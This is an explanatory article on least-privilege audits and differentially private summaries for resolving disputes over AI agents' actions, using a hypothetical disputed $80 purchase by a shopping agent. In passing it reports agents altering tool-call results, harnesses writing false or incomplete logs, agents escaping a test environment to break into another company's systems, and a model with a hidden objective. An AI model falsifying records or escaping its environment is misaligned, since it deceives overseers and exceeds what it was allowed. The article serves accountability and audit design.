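# Least-privilege audits and differentially private summaries for settling claims about AI agents

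## Claims about AI agents and the private records that settle them

Least-privilege audits and differentially private summaries are two ways to check what an AI agent did without opening all of its records. A least-privilege audit gives whoever decides a dispute only the access needed to check one stated claim. A differentially private summary gives totals over many of the agent's runs, with a measured amount of random noise added so that readers learn very little about any single run. Both terms are older than AI agents, but the proposal to use them on agents' records appeared in December 2025, in a short paper about insurance.

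An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, describes the model as working in a loop in which it reasons about its goal, takes a step, looks at the result and repeats until the job is done. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. A layer of ordinary code around the model, called the harness, passes these calls on and can also ask the user for permission and write the log.

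### What a trace contains

The record of an agent's run is its trace, and it can be large. OpenAI records traces by default for new sessions with its agents. A trace can include the agent's instructions, the user's messages, the model's responses, and each tool call with its arguments and result. OpenAI's developer guide *Tracing* describes one recorded turn of 97 seconds in which an agent and two helper agents produced 11 model responses, made 10 tool calls and used about 252,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

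Usually, very little of this is relevant to a dispute. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that pays users when an agent breaks a promise, and its traces contain only tool calls and permission decisions. A sample log entry in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) is even smaller. It fits on a few lines and contains the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient of an email, a fingerprint of the attachment, the approval the agent relied on, and the time.

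The company that runs the agent normally holds the trace, so a user with a complaint has to get her evidence from the party she is complaining about. Hua and colleagues count this among the main defects of current recourse.

### A disputed purchase

Suppose a vendor runs a shopping agent for thousands of customers. Each customer keeps a list of approved merchants, and the vendor's approval rule allows the agent to pay only merchants on that list at the time of payment. One evening in March, a customer has the agent reorder her blood-pressure tablets, send a birthday present to her brother's flat, and buy walking boots for $80. She says she never approved the shop that sold the boots, and she wants her money back.

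Her claim is a single-event claim because it concerns one identified action. Whether it is true depends on who received the $80 and which merchants were on her list at that moment. The vendor has told its business partners that at most 1% of March's 10,000 sessions broke the approval rule. That is a rate claim, a statement about many sessions taken together, and it allows up to 100 violations. Both claims can be true, since her session may be one of the 100. Her own trace could be enough to settle her claim, but the vendor's claim depends on 10,000 traces, nearly all of them from people who aren't involved in her dispute.

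Insurers use "claim" to mean a demand for compensation, while auditors use it to mean an assertion about conduct. Hua and colleagues use the insurers' sense, in which a user files a claim and receives a payout if the agent broke its promise. Zhao's example of the auditors' sense is a firm that states that "a person approves every external email", where the question is which records would show whether that is true. The customer's demand for $80 is a claim in the insurers' sense, but whether it succeeds depends on an assertion in the auditors' sense. The vendor's 1% is only an assertion, though a contract or a finding of compliance may depend on it. From here on, "claim" covers both senses and means a statement about an agent's conduct on which a decision depends. The adjudicator is whoever decides the claim, whether an insurer, an auditor or an arbitrator.

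Lawyers and payment companies already expect disputes of this kind. Mondaq's legal alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says that under US law a customer who hands over payment credentials usually has little recourse against the bank, and that it is unsettled whether the user or the platform bears the risk when the platform's agent exceeds its instructions. Visa now requires such platforms to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and preserve transaction records. A second Mondaq alert, *Who Said 'Buy'?*, advises companies to check whether their contracts give them access to the agent logs they would need in a dispute. The Paypers' news report *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* says that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. In the same report, a company that sells dispute-handling software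 warns that the industry has barely begun to build procedures for contested agent purchases, though the company has an interest in saying so.

### What else the trace gives away

If the vendor gives the adjudicator the whole trace of the March session, the adjudicator learns who received the $80 and also about the tablets.

Such leaks go beyond facts that are stated outright. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can profile a user from tool calls alone, without seeing the conversation. They invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each, had an agent carry out tasks for them in four areas of life, and collected 67,950 tool calls. The model guessed 17.97% of the attributes correctly without any trace and 26.25% with the trace of one task. Shopping traces were the most revealing, at 31.86%. The model almost never guessed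 exact identifiers such as names and phone numbers, with only 35 correct guesses in 16,000.

An average gain of eight points is modest, and the users were synthetic, so real shoppers' traces may leak more or less. The more useful result for audits is that the leak came from the arguments of the calls. Given only tool names, descriptions and the order of calls, the model did worse than blind guessing (14.53%). Adding the arguments raised its score to 27.71%. An adjudicator needs some arguments, because one of them identifies the merchant who received the $80. But the adjudicator needs only the arguments of the disputed payment, and the trace holds those of every call.

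Traces also contain data about people who never used the agent, such as the brother, whose address is in the customer's trace. Agents that share a job may send each other far more data than any of them needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user. In the paper's tests, private data that the task did not call for appeared in 68.8% of messages between agents and 27.2% of final answers. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o, but the same kind of leak is possible in any system whose agents write to each other, and a full trace preserves every such message.

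The trace can also expose the vendor's secrets, because it contains the vendor's instructions to the agent and the sequence of steps can reveal how the product works. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) measured this on 75 specialised tasks for which agents had private "skill" files containing formulas, thresholds and procedures. They gave other agents the raw traces without the files. Those agents recovered between 44.7% and 67.1% of the improvement the files would have brought, depending on how they reused the traces. A competitor that could obtain traces by filing disputes would have an easy way to copy the product, so the vendor has a legitimate reason to resist disclosure even when it has nothing to hide about the boots.

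OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used logging standard, warns that prompts, tool arguments and tool results may contain sensitive information, and makes recording them optional. A vendor that doesn't record them protects its customers' privacy but may also lose the name of the shop that received the $80. The standard also suggests keeping the sensitive content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the log, which is better for settling disputes.

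Blacking out names afterwards fails differently, because it can remove the evidence needed to settle a claim and still leave people identifiable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated failures in which an agent returned the wrong customer's records. To diagnose the fault, an engineer has to know whether the records belong to the customer in the request, but not who that customer is. Pattern-based redaction replaced both identifiers with placeholders, so they could no longer be compared. It also left traces of the customer's identity elsewhere, in one case an encoded email address in a notification, and a matching program could still single out the right customer in 225 of 240 runs. Similarly, the adjudicator in the boots dispute has to know whether the shop was on the list, but not what else was on it.

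*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends separate views of an agent's action for developers, auditors, users and affected outsiders, because each group needs different evidence. A full trace may expose sensitive data, and a short summary may leave out what a complainant needs. Each view would be tied to the same action and the same source record. This resembles a least-privilege audit, though the paper does not work out what each view should contain for a given claim.

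### The insurance proposal

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) brought the two ideas to agents, though it is mainly about money. On an open network, anyone can launch an agent under a new name, let it misbehave and abandon the name. One answer is to make every agent lock up a deposit that it forfeits if it does harm. Hu and Chen propose that a specialist put up the deposit instead.

Their scheme has four roles. The agent does the work and pays premiums. An insurer, which may itself be an agent, locks up a stake on the agent's behalf and loses it if the agent is found to have done wrong. The user delegates tasks and can file a claim, with evidence and a small bond. The verifier settles disputes that the other parties cannot. In the boots case, the customer would first go to the insurer, which would inspect the logs and either pay or refuse. If it refused, she could escalate by posting a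 further bond. The insurer would have to match it, and the verifier would then decide. The loser would forfeit its bond and pay the verifier's fee. Hu and Chen use game theory to prove that, under stated assumptions, everyone does best by behaving honestly.

An insurer with its own money at risk wants to see what the agent does, and an agent that needs insurance has a reason to let it. So the agent grants the insurer privileged access, such as permission to read its private logs, without having to publish them.

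This limits who can read the trace but doesn't shorten it, so the insurer can still read about the tablets and the brother. Hu and Chen also imagine several insurers per agent, say one for safety and one for financial conduct, all of whom could read the trace. When a dispute reaches the verifier, the policy between agent and insurer determines which evidence is admissible, but Hu and Chen don't specify how much of the trace the verifier should see.

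Hu and Chen discuss that gap near the end of their paper, in a paragraph on open problems. In one sentence they propose "least-privilege audits" that reveal only what a claim requires. In the next they call differentially private audit summaries, along with another technique, "promising but underexplored". They do not specify how the audits or the summaries would work, and they test neither.

### Five tools in plain words

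Attempts to fill in the proposal draw on a small set of techniques from cryptography, hardware security and statistics.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the $80 gives a completely different one, so the hash identifies the file.

A vendor can commit to a trace by publishing its hash on the night of the purchase. The vendor can then keep the trace private, but if it later swaps in an altered version, the hash won't match. In the system of Hua and colleagues, the logging software signs a fresh hash after every record and sends it to the user, and at intervals it also posts one to a public blockchain. They want to guard against tampering by the agent as well as the vendor. They cite an investigation of a 2026 security breach by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,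 which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A commitment can expose later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start. A plain hash also fails to hide something guessable, such as a shop's name, because anyone can hash a list of shops and look for the match. The usual remedy is to mix in a secret random number before hashing.

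A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps the data inside it hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also prove to an outsider which program it is running. This feature, called remote attestation, works without physical access to the machine (*AI Identity*, 2026). The vendor could load the March trace and a small checking program into a TEE, and the adjudicator would receive only the program's answer. The adjudicator would still have to know what the program does, since the proof only establishes which code ran (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). TEEs are also vulnerable to attacks that recover hidden data from a chip's timing or power use, according to *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which builds private audits on them.

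A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of special hardware. It lets a reader verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. Here the statement might be that the shop in this committed payment record is not on this committed list. The adjudicator checks the proof and learns that the agent broke the rule, without seeing the list or the name of the shop. Hua and colleagues mention such proofs as a possible replacement for the trusted verifier in their system, but the version they built relies on the verifier.

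Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would have been almost as likely with any one person's or session's data removed. The standard method is to add random noise. The privacy budget, written ε, limits how much one person or session can change the odds of any result, and a smaller ε generally means more noise. If 83 of the vendor's 10,000 March sessions broke the approval rule, the vendor might publish 85 or 80. An error of two or three hardly matters when checking the count against a limit of 100 violations. But the customer cannot use the published figure to find out whether her session was among the 83, because the noise hides each session's effect on the count.

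## What evidence a claim needs before anything can be withheld

The vendor in the boots dispute cannot decide which parts of the trace to withhold until both sides know what the adjudicator has to see. Under Zhao's proposal for working that out, a claim about an agent is auditable when the parties have specified, before any verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding. The records must be obtainable, and each needs a named writer, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

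The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it names no policy, period or record. "A person approves every external email" is more specific but fails for the same reason. The customer's complaint passes once its details are specified. The policy is the vendor's approval rule as it stood in March, and the scope is the one payment of $80. The records are the payment record, which her card company can supply, and the history of her merchant list, which the vendor keeps. Her claim succeeds if the money went to a shop that was not on the list at the time of payment.

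Zhao adapts the test from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner asks before taking on a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. In a dispute, settling the rule first also prevents either side from picking the records after learning what is in them.

### Three verdicts

Zhao's decision rule applies to claims that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one authentic in-scope action broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if every action conforms and there is coverage, meaning evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

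The customer claims the opposite, that a violation happened, so any evidence that contradicts "every March payment went to an approved merchant" supports her.

The third verdict comes from an earlier framework for judging single actions, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao helped to write. The paper proved that a rule is undecidable whenever the log lacks a field that the rule depends on, however many events the log holds. In one example, the log records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can tell whether the call was allowed.

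Nian and colleagues want an auditor to be able to establish five things: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context is easy to overlook. An email that looks clean may have been a second attempt after a policy check blocked the first, and an auditor can't tell if the log omits the blocked attempt. They treat privacy as a constraint on how to collect and keep evidence, not as a sixth requirement. Better records need not slow an agent much. In their tests, checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

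### The proofs and their consequence for disclosure

Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party writes its own records and may leave out an action, but never records one that did not happen. They also assume that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

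If two possible histories of March leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must give the same verdict in both because its verdict depends only on the records. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

A single action can be enough to contradict the claim despite this obstacle. If authentic records show an in-scope action and the complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is false, whatever other records contain.

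Supporting a claim is much harder. If an auditor reads only the vendor's own log, and every payment in it complies, the agent could still have made another payment in March, to an unapproved shop, that the vendor left out. The log would be the same in either case, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". The same argument applies to any log that the audited party alone controls, and to any independent record that could miss a violating action. Similarly, if only the audited party recorded the approvals, it is always possible that no person gave them.

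These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for support. For example, a gateway helps only if no action can bypass it. The model's assumption that the audited party never invents an action favors that party. Without it, claims would be even harder to support.

The lemma also gives a test for what the vendor may withhold, though Zhao does not use it that way. An adjudicator decides from the records it is shown, so redacting a field has the same effect as never recording it. The vendor can therefore hide the tablets and the brother's address, but it cannot hide who received the $80 unless it provides a trustworthy substitute, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

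The records of one action may be enough to contradict a blanket claim, given some assurance that the approval log is complete, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action in scope. A reliable count or proof covering all the traces might provide that evidence without the adjudicator having to read each one. A handful of traces chosen by the vendor will not be enough.

The vendor's 1% claim allows exceptions, so Zhao's rule does not cover it directly, but similar reasoning applies. An auditor would need 101 authentic violations among the 10,000 sessions to contradict it. If the records show 83, another 18 unrecorded violations would make the claim false, so the vendor has to show that the records aren't missing that many. Zhao leaves aside sampling, which auditors use routinely. A random sample could support a rate claim to a stated level of confidence, but only if the auditor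 draws it from a complete list of sessions.

### The email case

Zhao applies the rule to a hypothetical teaching case, in which no agent ran and nothing was measured. A firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents out, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, the firm's authorization server must hold a grant (a recorded permission) that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. This version is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

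The agent, the authorization server, and the mail gateway each write a log relevant to the claim. Every external email must pass through the gateway. Zhao examines the claim under five states of evidence.

An auditor who has only the agent's configuration learns that the agent can email any domain and that an approval step exists. The configuration contains no record of emails sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true.

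In the second state, the three logs agree about one email. The server recorded a person's approval four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery, with the same recipient and hash. That email complied, but the March claim still depends on all the other emails.

The third state concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window but no grant. This email alone contradicts the March claim, because the gateway recorded its delivery and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant that covers it.

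For another email, the firm lost that hour's server log in a storage migration. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable and reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

In the last state, the agent's log is signed and the signature verifies, but the log lists three external emails with attachments while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on the fourth email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of the sending program, shows who sent it.

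The independent writers here are other departments of the same firm. An internal auditor may accept that, but an outsider with a grievance has less reason to. The boots customer is in a better position because her card company does not work for the vendor.

### What records cannot settle

The confirmation in the chat window shows that the interface logged an event under someone's account. Neither it nor a proper grant would show that the person read the email, and according to Zhao, no record can show what an approver understood or intended. Legal responsibility is a separate question. Four of the six common claims that Zhao analyses illustrate the limits of what records can show.

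| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | A user-approved grant covering each action and its arguments, valid when the action ran | What the approver understood |
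| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy version in force, checked against records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Matching identifiers for the model, the tools and the controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |

*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, requires a decision to include a statement of what its record does not establish. For an approval claim, the statement would have to make clear that the verdict concerns only a click and a permission.

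### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Vendors often offer signed, hash-chained logs as audit trails. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks every later link. A signature shows who vouched for the entries. Publishing the latest hash commits the vendor to the whole chain.

None of this reveals an action that was never logged. The chain covers only the entries that exist, so if an agent sends four emails and only three are logged, the chain still verifies. Some designers acknowledge this limit, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

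Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real agent software in *Hearsay*. They gave one coding harness a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the record omitted a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it contained a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain still verified in every run, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 false records.

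Dai and colleagues keep a ledger of what passes between the harness and the model, which processes start, and which files change. One mechanical check looks for ledger entries missing from the harness's record, and another looks for entries in the record that the ledger lacks. On 115 altered records in five formats, the checks found 109 alterations without the originals to compare against. The researchers call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. False alarms are harder to judge because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records. The checks flagged 37 of 115 clean records without those later exemptions, and only one with them.

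They therefore ran another test with every rule fixed beforehand. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Fifteen of the clean records looked complete, but the checks correctly found that material was missing. Nobody had tampered with these records. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, had rejected some of the model's replies and logged neither the replies nor the rejections.

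Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second account. The best AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Stronger models may notice more edits, but by Zhao's lemma no reader can detect an omission that leaves a record an honest run could also have produced.

The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, which are very different from a month of shopping. They also assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In the boots dispute that would be the vendor, unless someone else keeps a copy. The model's provider may be able to help, since Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and all of them matched the ledger exactly. For now, vendors would have to build such a ledger themselves. Of the 16 agent frameworks examined,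 13 kept no record of this kind, and the other three kept only a log written by the framework itself, which an outsider couldn't check without trusting the framework.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose numbering every entry on each channel through which an agent acts, so that a missing number exposes a gap. This works only on channels that someone watches. Their design, which they have not tested, therefore requires the operator to list the watched channels and the known unwatched ones publicly before the agent starts work. An adjudicator could then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody promised to collect.

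A second record is also a second store of private data. The ledger in *Hearsay* has to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, so for the shopping agent it would also contain the tablets and the brother's address. Zhao doesn't analyse privacy or data minimisation, but advises keeping only the fields the decision rule needs in the second record, and limiting access and retention. A card company's payment record already comes close to that, since it includes the merchant, the amount and the time, but not the conversation that led to the purchase.

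*Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests another approach, in which the service that receives an agent's action signs an encrypted receipt. The agent's owner can read the receipt, but the company operating the agent never holds the key. If the boot shop issued one, the customer could use it as evidence, and the vendor could neither forge nor read it. But the customer would have a complete set of receipts only if every shop took part.

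### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and some built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the period of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not require a record from any source other than the system itself, so a company could comply and still be unable to support a claim about what its agent did.

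The European Commission's *Article 26* text also requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If someone disputes an agent's action seven months later, the company may have lawfully deleted the log.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. In general, systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission may limit the logging requirement for some Annex I products where sector law gives equivalent protection. A shopping agent probably falls outside both annexes,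 so the boots customer would have to rely on her contract, her card company and whatever the vendor chose to record.

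## What least privilege means for an audit, and whether auditors need more

The boots dispute depends on who received the $80 and whether that shop was on the customer's list. Computer security has a principle for handling the rest of the trace, called least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The passage, which Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reprints, gives practical reasons. Limiting privileges reduces the damage from an accident or error. It also gives privileged programs fewer ways to affect one another, which makes misuse less likely, and leaves fewer programs to check if someone does suspect misuse.

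The same reasons apply to an arbitrator, who uses the vendor's records only to reach a verdict. If the arbitrator receives only one payment record, a thief who steals the arbitrator's laptop gets that record instead of the records of a whole evening's shopping. If the brother's address appears on the internet, nobody has to ask whether the arbitrator leaked it, because the arbitrator never had it.

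Restricting a person's access differs from restricting a program's. An arbitrator whose access has ended still remembers what they have read. An arbitrator who lacks a necessary record may also decide the case wrongly without anyone noticing, whereas a program that lacks a necessary permission usually stops with an error.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. In an audit, the prescript could require anyone who wants a record to first state the claim and explain how the record would help settle it.

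### A definition in five parts

A least-privilege audit gives the adjudicator only the access needed to reach a verdict on one stated claim. It limits who sees the evidence, which records they see, which fields of those records they see, which questions they may ask, and how long the access lasts.

| | The customer's claim about the boots | The vendor's 1% claim about March |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees | One arbitrator | One auditor who does not work for the vendor |
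| Which records | The $80 payment, and the merchant list at that moment | A random sample from a complete list of the 10,000 sessions, or all of them if a program does the reading |
| Which fields | The recipient and time of the payment, and the entries on the list | The recipient of each payment, and whether that customer had approved it |
| Which questions | Was the shop on the list when the agent paid? | Did more than 100 sessions break the rule? |
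| How long | Until the verdict and any appeal | Until the report and any challenge to it |

Access is sufficient if it leads to the same verdict as full access would. An audit is least-privilege if its access is sufficient and every part of that access is needed, meaning that it would stop being sufficient if the vendor took any part away. Without the comparison to full access, an audit in which the adjudicator saw nothing and always answered "undecidable" would qualify as least-privilege.

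More than one set of records can meet this definition. The arbitrator could use either the vendor's payment record or the card company's to learn who received the $80. Either record is enough when combined with the merchant list, and neither contains the other. The vendor's record might reveal part of the agent's instructions, while the card company's might include the customer's billing address, so the parties have to decide which exposure is worse.

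To judge whether a narrow audit is sufficient, the parties have to reason from the claim and the policy, as Zhao does, or test in advance on cases where full access harms nobody. They can't check during a live dispute by running the full audit alongside the narrow one, because that would expose everything the narrow audit was supposed to protect.

The ideal is stricter than the definition, because the adjudicator should learn only the verdict and whatever follows from it and from facts they already knew. Cryptographers make this exact by requiring that anything the adjudicator could work out after the audit, they could also have worked out from the claim, their earlier knowledge and the verdict alone. If the customer has named the shop and wins, the arbitrator necessarily learns that this shop was not on her list. But an arbitrator who reads the list also learns where else she shops, so even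 a very narrow disclosure of records can fall short of the ideal.

### Neighbouring ideas

Least privilege for the agent itself limits what it can do before anything goes wrong. If the payment service had refused every shop that wasn't on the list, the customer would not have lost her $80. Narrow permissions also keep the trace short, since an agent that cannot open an address book won't copy addresses into its log. Audits are still needed, because the customer and the vendor may disagree about whether the limits worked.

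Data minimisation is a legal duty under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. The duty covers collection and storage as well as disclosure, but it applies only to personal data, so it doesn't protect the vendor's secret instructions. It can also hinder an audit if it leads a vendor not to record who received each payment.

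A least-privilege audit starts with the claim and adds records until there are enough for a verdict. Redaction instead starts with the whole trace and removes whatever looks sensitive. It may remove an identifier that the arbitrator has to compare, as Xu, Wang and colleagues found, and leave in dozens of harmless-looking entries unrelated to the claim.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges privacy by whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* applies the theory to agents. Its checking tool breaks each flow into the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. An agent that books a medical appointment, for example, should send the patient's relevant history but not unnecessary insurance details. In a dispute, the theory would judge disclosure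 by what people expect an arbitrator to see, whereas a least-privilege audit limits disclosure to what the verdict requires, which may be much less. If arbitrators customarily read the whole file, sending it may meet expectations even when the verdict requires only part of it.

The idea closest to a least-privilege audit is structured transparency, which Bluemke, Collins and colleagues define in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* as allowing the appropriate use of information while preventing inappropriate use. The paper describes several obstacles to this. Anyone who receives information can copy it. The relevant fact often comes bundled with others, as when a driving licence shown in a bar to prove age also shows height. The holder can edit the information before passing it on. A trusted overseer could deal with all of these problems,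 but would then know more than anyone else and would also need oversight.

Their answer has five parts, each of which has a counterpart in the boots dispute:

- Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. A checking program could compare the payment with the merchant list while both stay hidden from the arbitrator.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the private inputs. The program's answer should reveal nothing about the tablets.
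- Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from. The card company could sign its record of the $80.
- Output verification lets the recipient check the processing. The arbitrator would need evidence that the agreed program ran, and ran correctly.
- Flow governance assures everyone with a stake that the information will be used only as they agreed. The vendor should not be able to change the program without the customer's consent.

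A least-privilege audit applies structured transparency to a single claim. Structured transparency also covers work that doesn't start from a claim. Bluemke and colleagues, for example, describe a project by Twitter, Microsoft and three governments to let outside researchers study the companies' recommendation systems, using software originally written to analyse data that stays with its owner.

### Hard cases

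Limiting which records and fields an auditor can see doesn't help when the verdict itself is sensitive. Suppose the customer's employer claims that her agent bought blood-pressure tablets in March. Even after a perfect least-privilege audit, the employer would still learn whether she takes them. The remaining protection is to control who may bring a claim and who hears the result. An arbitrator who asked what the employer had at stake in the purchase would probably refuse to hear the case.

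If the customer's claim is vague, such as that the agent "mishandled my shopping", any entry could be relevant, so the least sufficient access is the whole trace. She can often narrow the claim herself if the vendor lets her read her own trace first. She already knows about the tablets, but she might learn something about how the vendor's product works.

The first answer may raise a new question. Suppose the shop was not on the list, and the vendor replies that the customer had asked the agent to add it but a software fault delayed the update. The arbitrator now needs the record of that request, which under a least-privilege audit would require a new application with its own stated reason. Access therefore grows one record at a time. Someone has to keep a running total, because after ten such applications the arbitrator may have read most of the evening's trace.

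Fixing the list of questions in advance prevents this, but it can make an audit too narrow. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These limits on people, questions and time don't by themselves make it a least-privilege audit. The access must also be sufficient, which is hard to judge from a redacted report.

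Finally, a party may word its claims to fish for data. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but several together can reveal a lot. Ten well-chosen questions can identify one amount among 1,024, and twenty can identify one shop among a million. The bonds in Hu and Chen's insurance scheme make each claim costly, but they won't deter a party that values the data more than the money. Requiring the claimant to show a loss from the particular payment makes fishing harder. An adjudicator could also treat a series of related claims as one large request.

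The vendor can learn from questions too. A vendor that hears which payment is under suspicion has a reason to delete that record, so it should commit to all of March's records before it hears the question. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem, because a developer that sees the test questions can prepare for them. In a 2025 position paper cited by Goyal and colleagues, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that effective outside evaluation requires "mutual privacy", meaning protection for the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's.

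### The argument for seeing less

The case for least-privilege audits depends on four premises: the parties can specify the claim in advance, they can name the records that would settle it, those records are true and complete, and an adjudicator who sees only those records decides as accurately as one who sees everything. If all four are true, wider access reduces privacy without making the decision more accurate.

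Many auditors would dispute that they can specify the claim in advance, because they are looking for problems nobody has yet described. They have mostly debated access to models. An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside. Goyal and colleagues recount that some researchers called this the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was insufficient for rigorous audits. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access failed to find it.

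This is a good argument for giving investigators broad access when they have no single claim to test, as when a regulator wonders what else the shopping agent might be doing. A least-privilege audit is unsuitable there. But a dispute usually concerns a specific claim, such as the customer's complaint about an $80 payment. Broad access also has a drawback. Goyal and colleagues note that evaluators inside a company can see a great deal but are less independent than outside auditors, who see less.

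Choosing the right records is hard even when everyone is honest. Nian and colleagues' example of an email that followed a blocked attempt shows that the meaning of an innocent-looking action can depend on an earlier entry. Microsoft's researchers met a related difficulty when they told language models to reason about which details a task required before sharing any. With Mistral 7B, a small, older model, leaks fell from 47.9% to 28.8%, but the model sometimes withheld details that the task needed, and its helpfulness score fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Training that rewarded both discretion and finishing the task brought leaks to 31.1% and helpfulness to 1.84. People who choose records for an audit must also avoid sharing too much or too little, and an audited party has an additional reason to leave things out.

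As one remedy, the vendor could disclose an index of every entry's type and time, but not its contents. The customer's side could then choose which entries to open. The index should reveal little about users, since Duan and colleagues found that tool names, descriptions and the order of calls did not help a model to profile them. The index would have to be complete, and confirming that again requires evidence from outside the vendor's own log.

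Narrow access also makes it harder to spot a false record, because the auditor has less to compare it with. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into two groups. In half the cases, the developer secretly reported the model's answer to a different input. The auditor was a detector program, scored from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection. With only the reported answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of how much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score and inner layers raised the detector's average score by roughly 0.19.

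But the arbitrator can also catch a false vendor record without seeing any more of the evening's shopping. They can compare it with the card company's record of the same $80. If the vendor altered the record later, a hash it published on the night of the purchase would also reveal the change.

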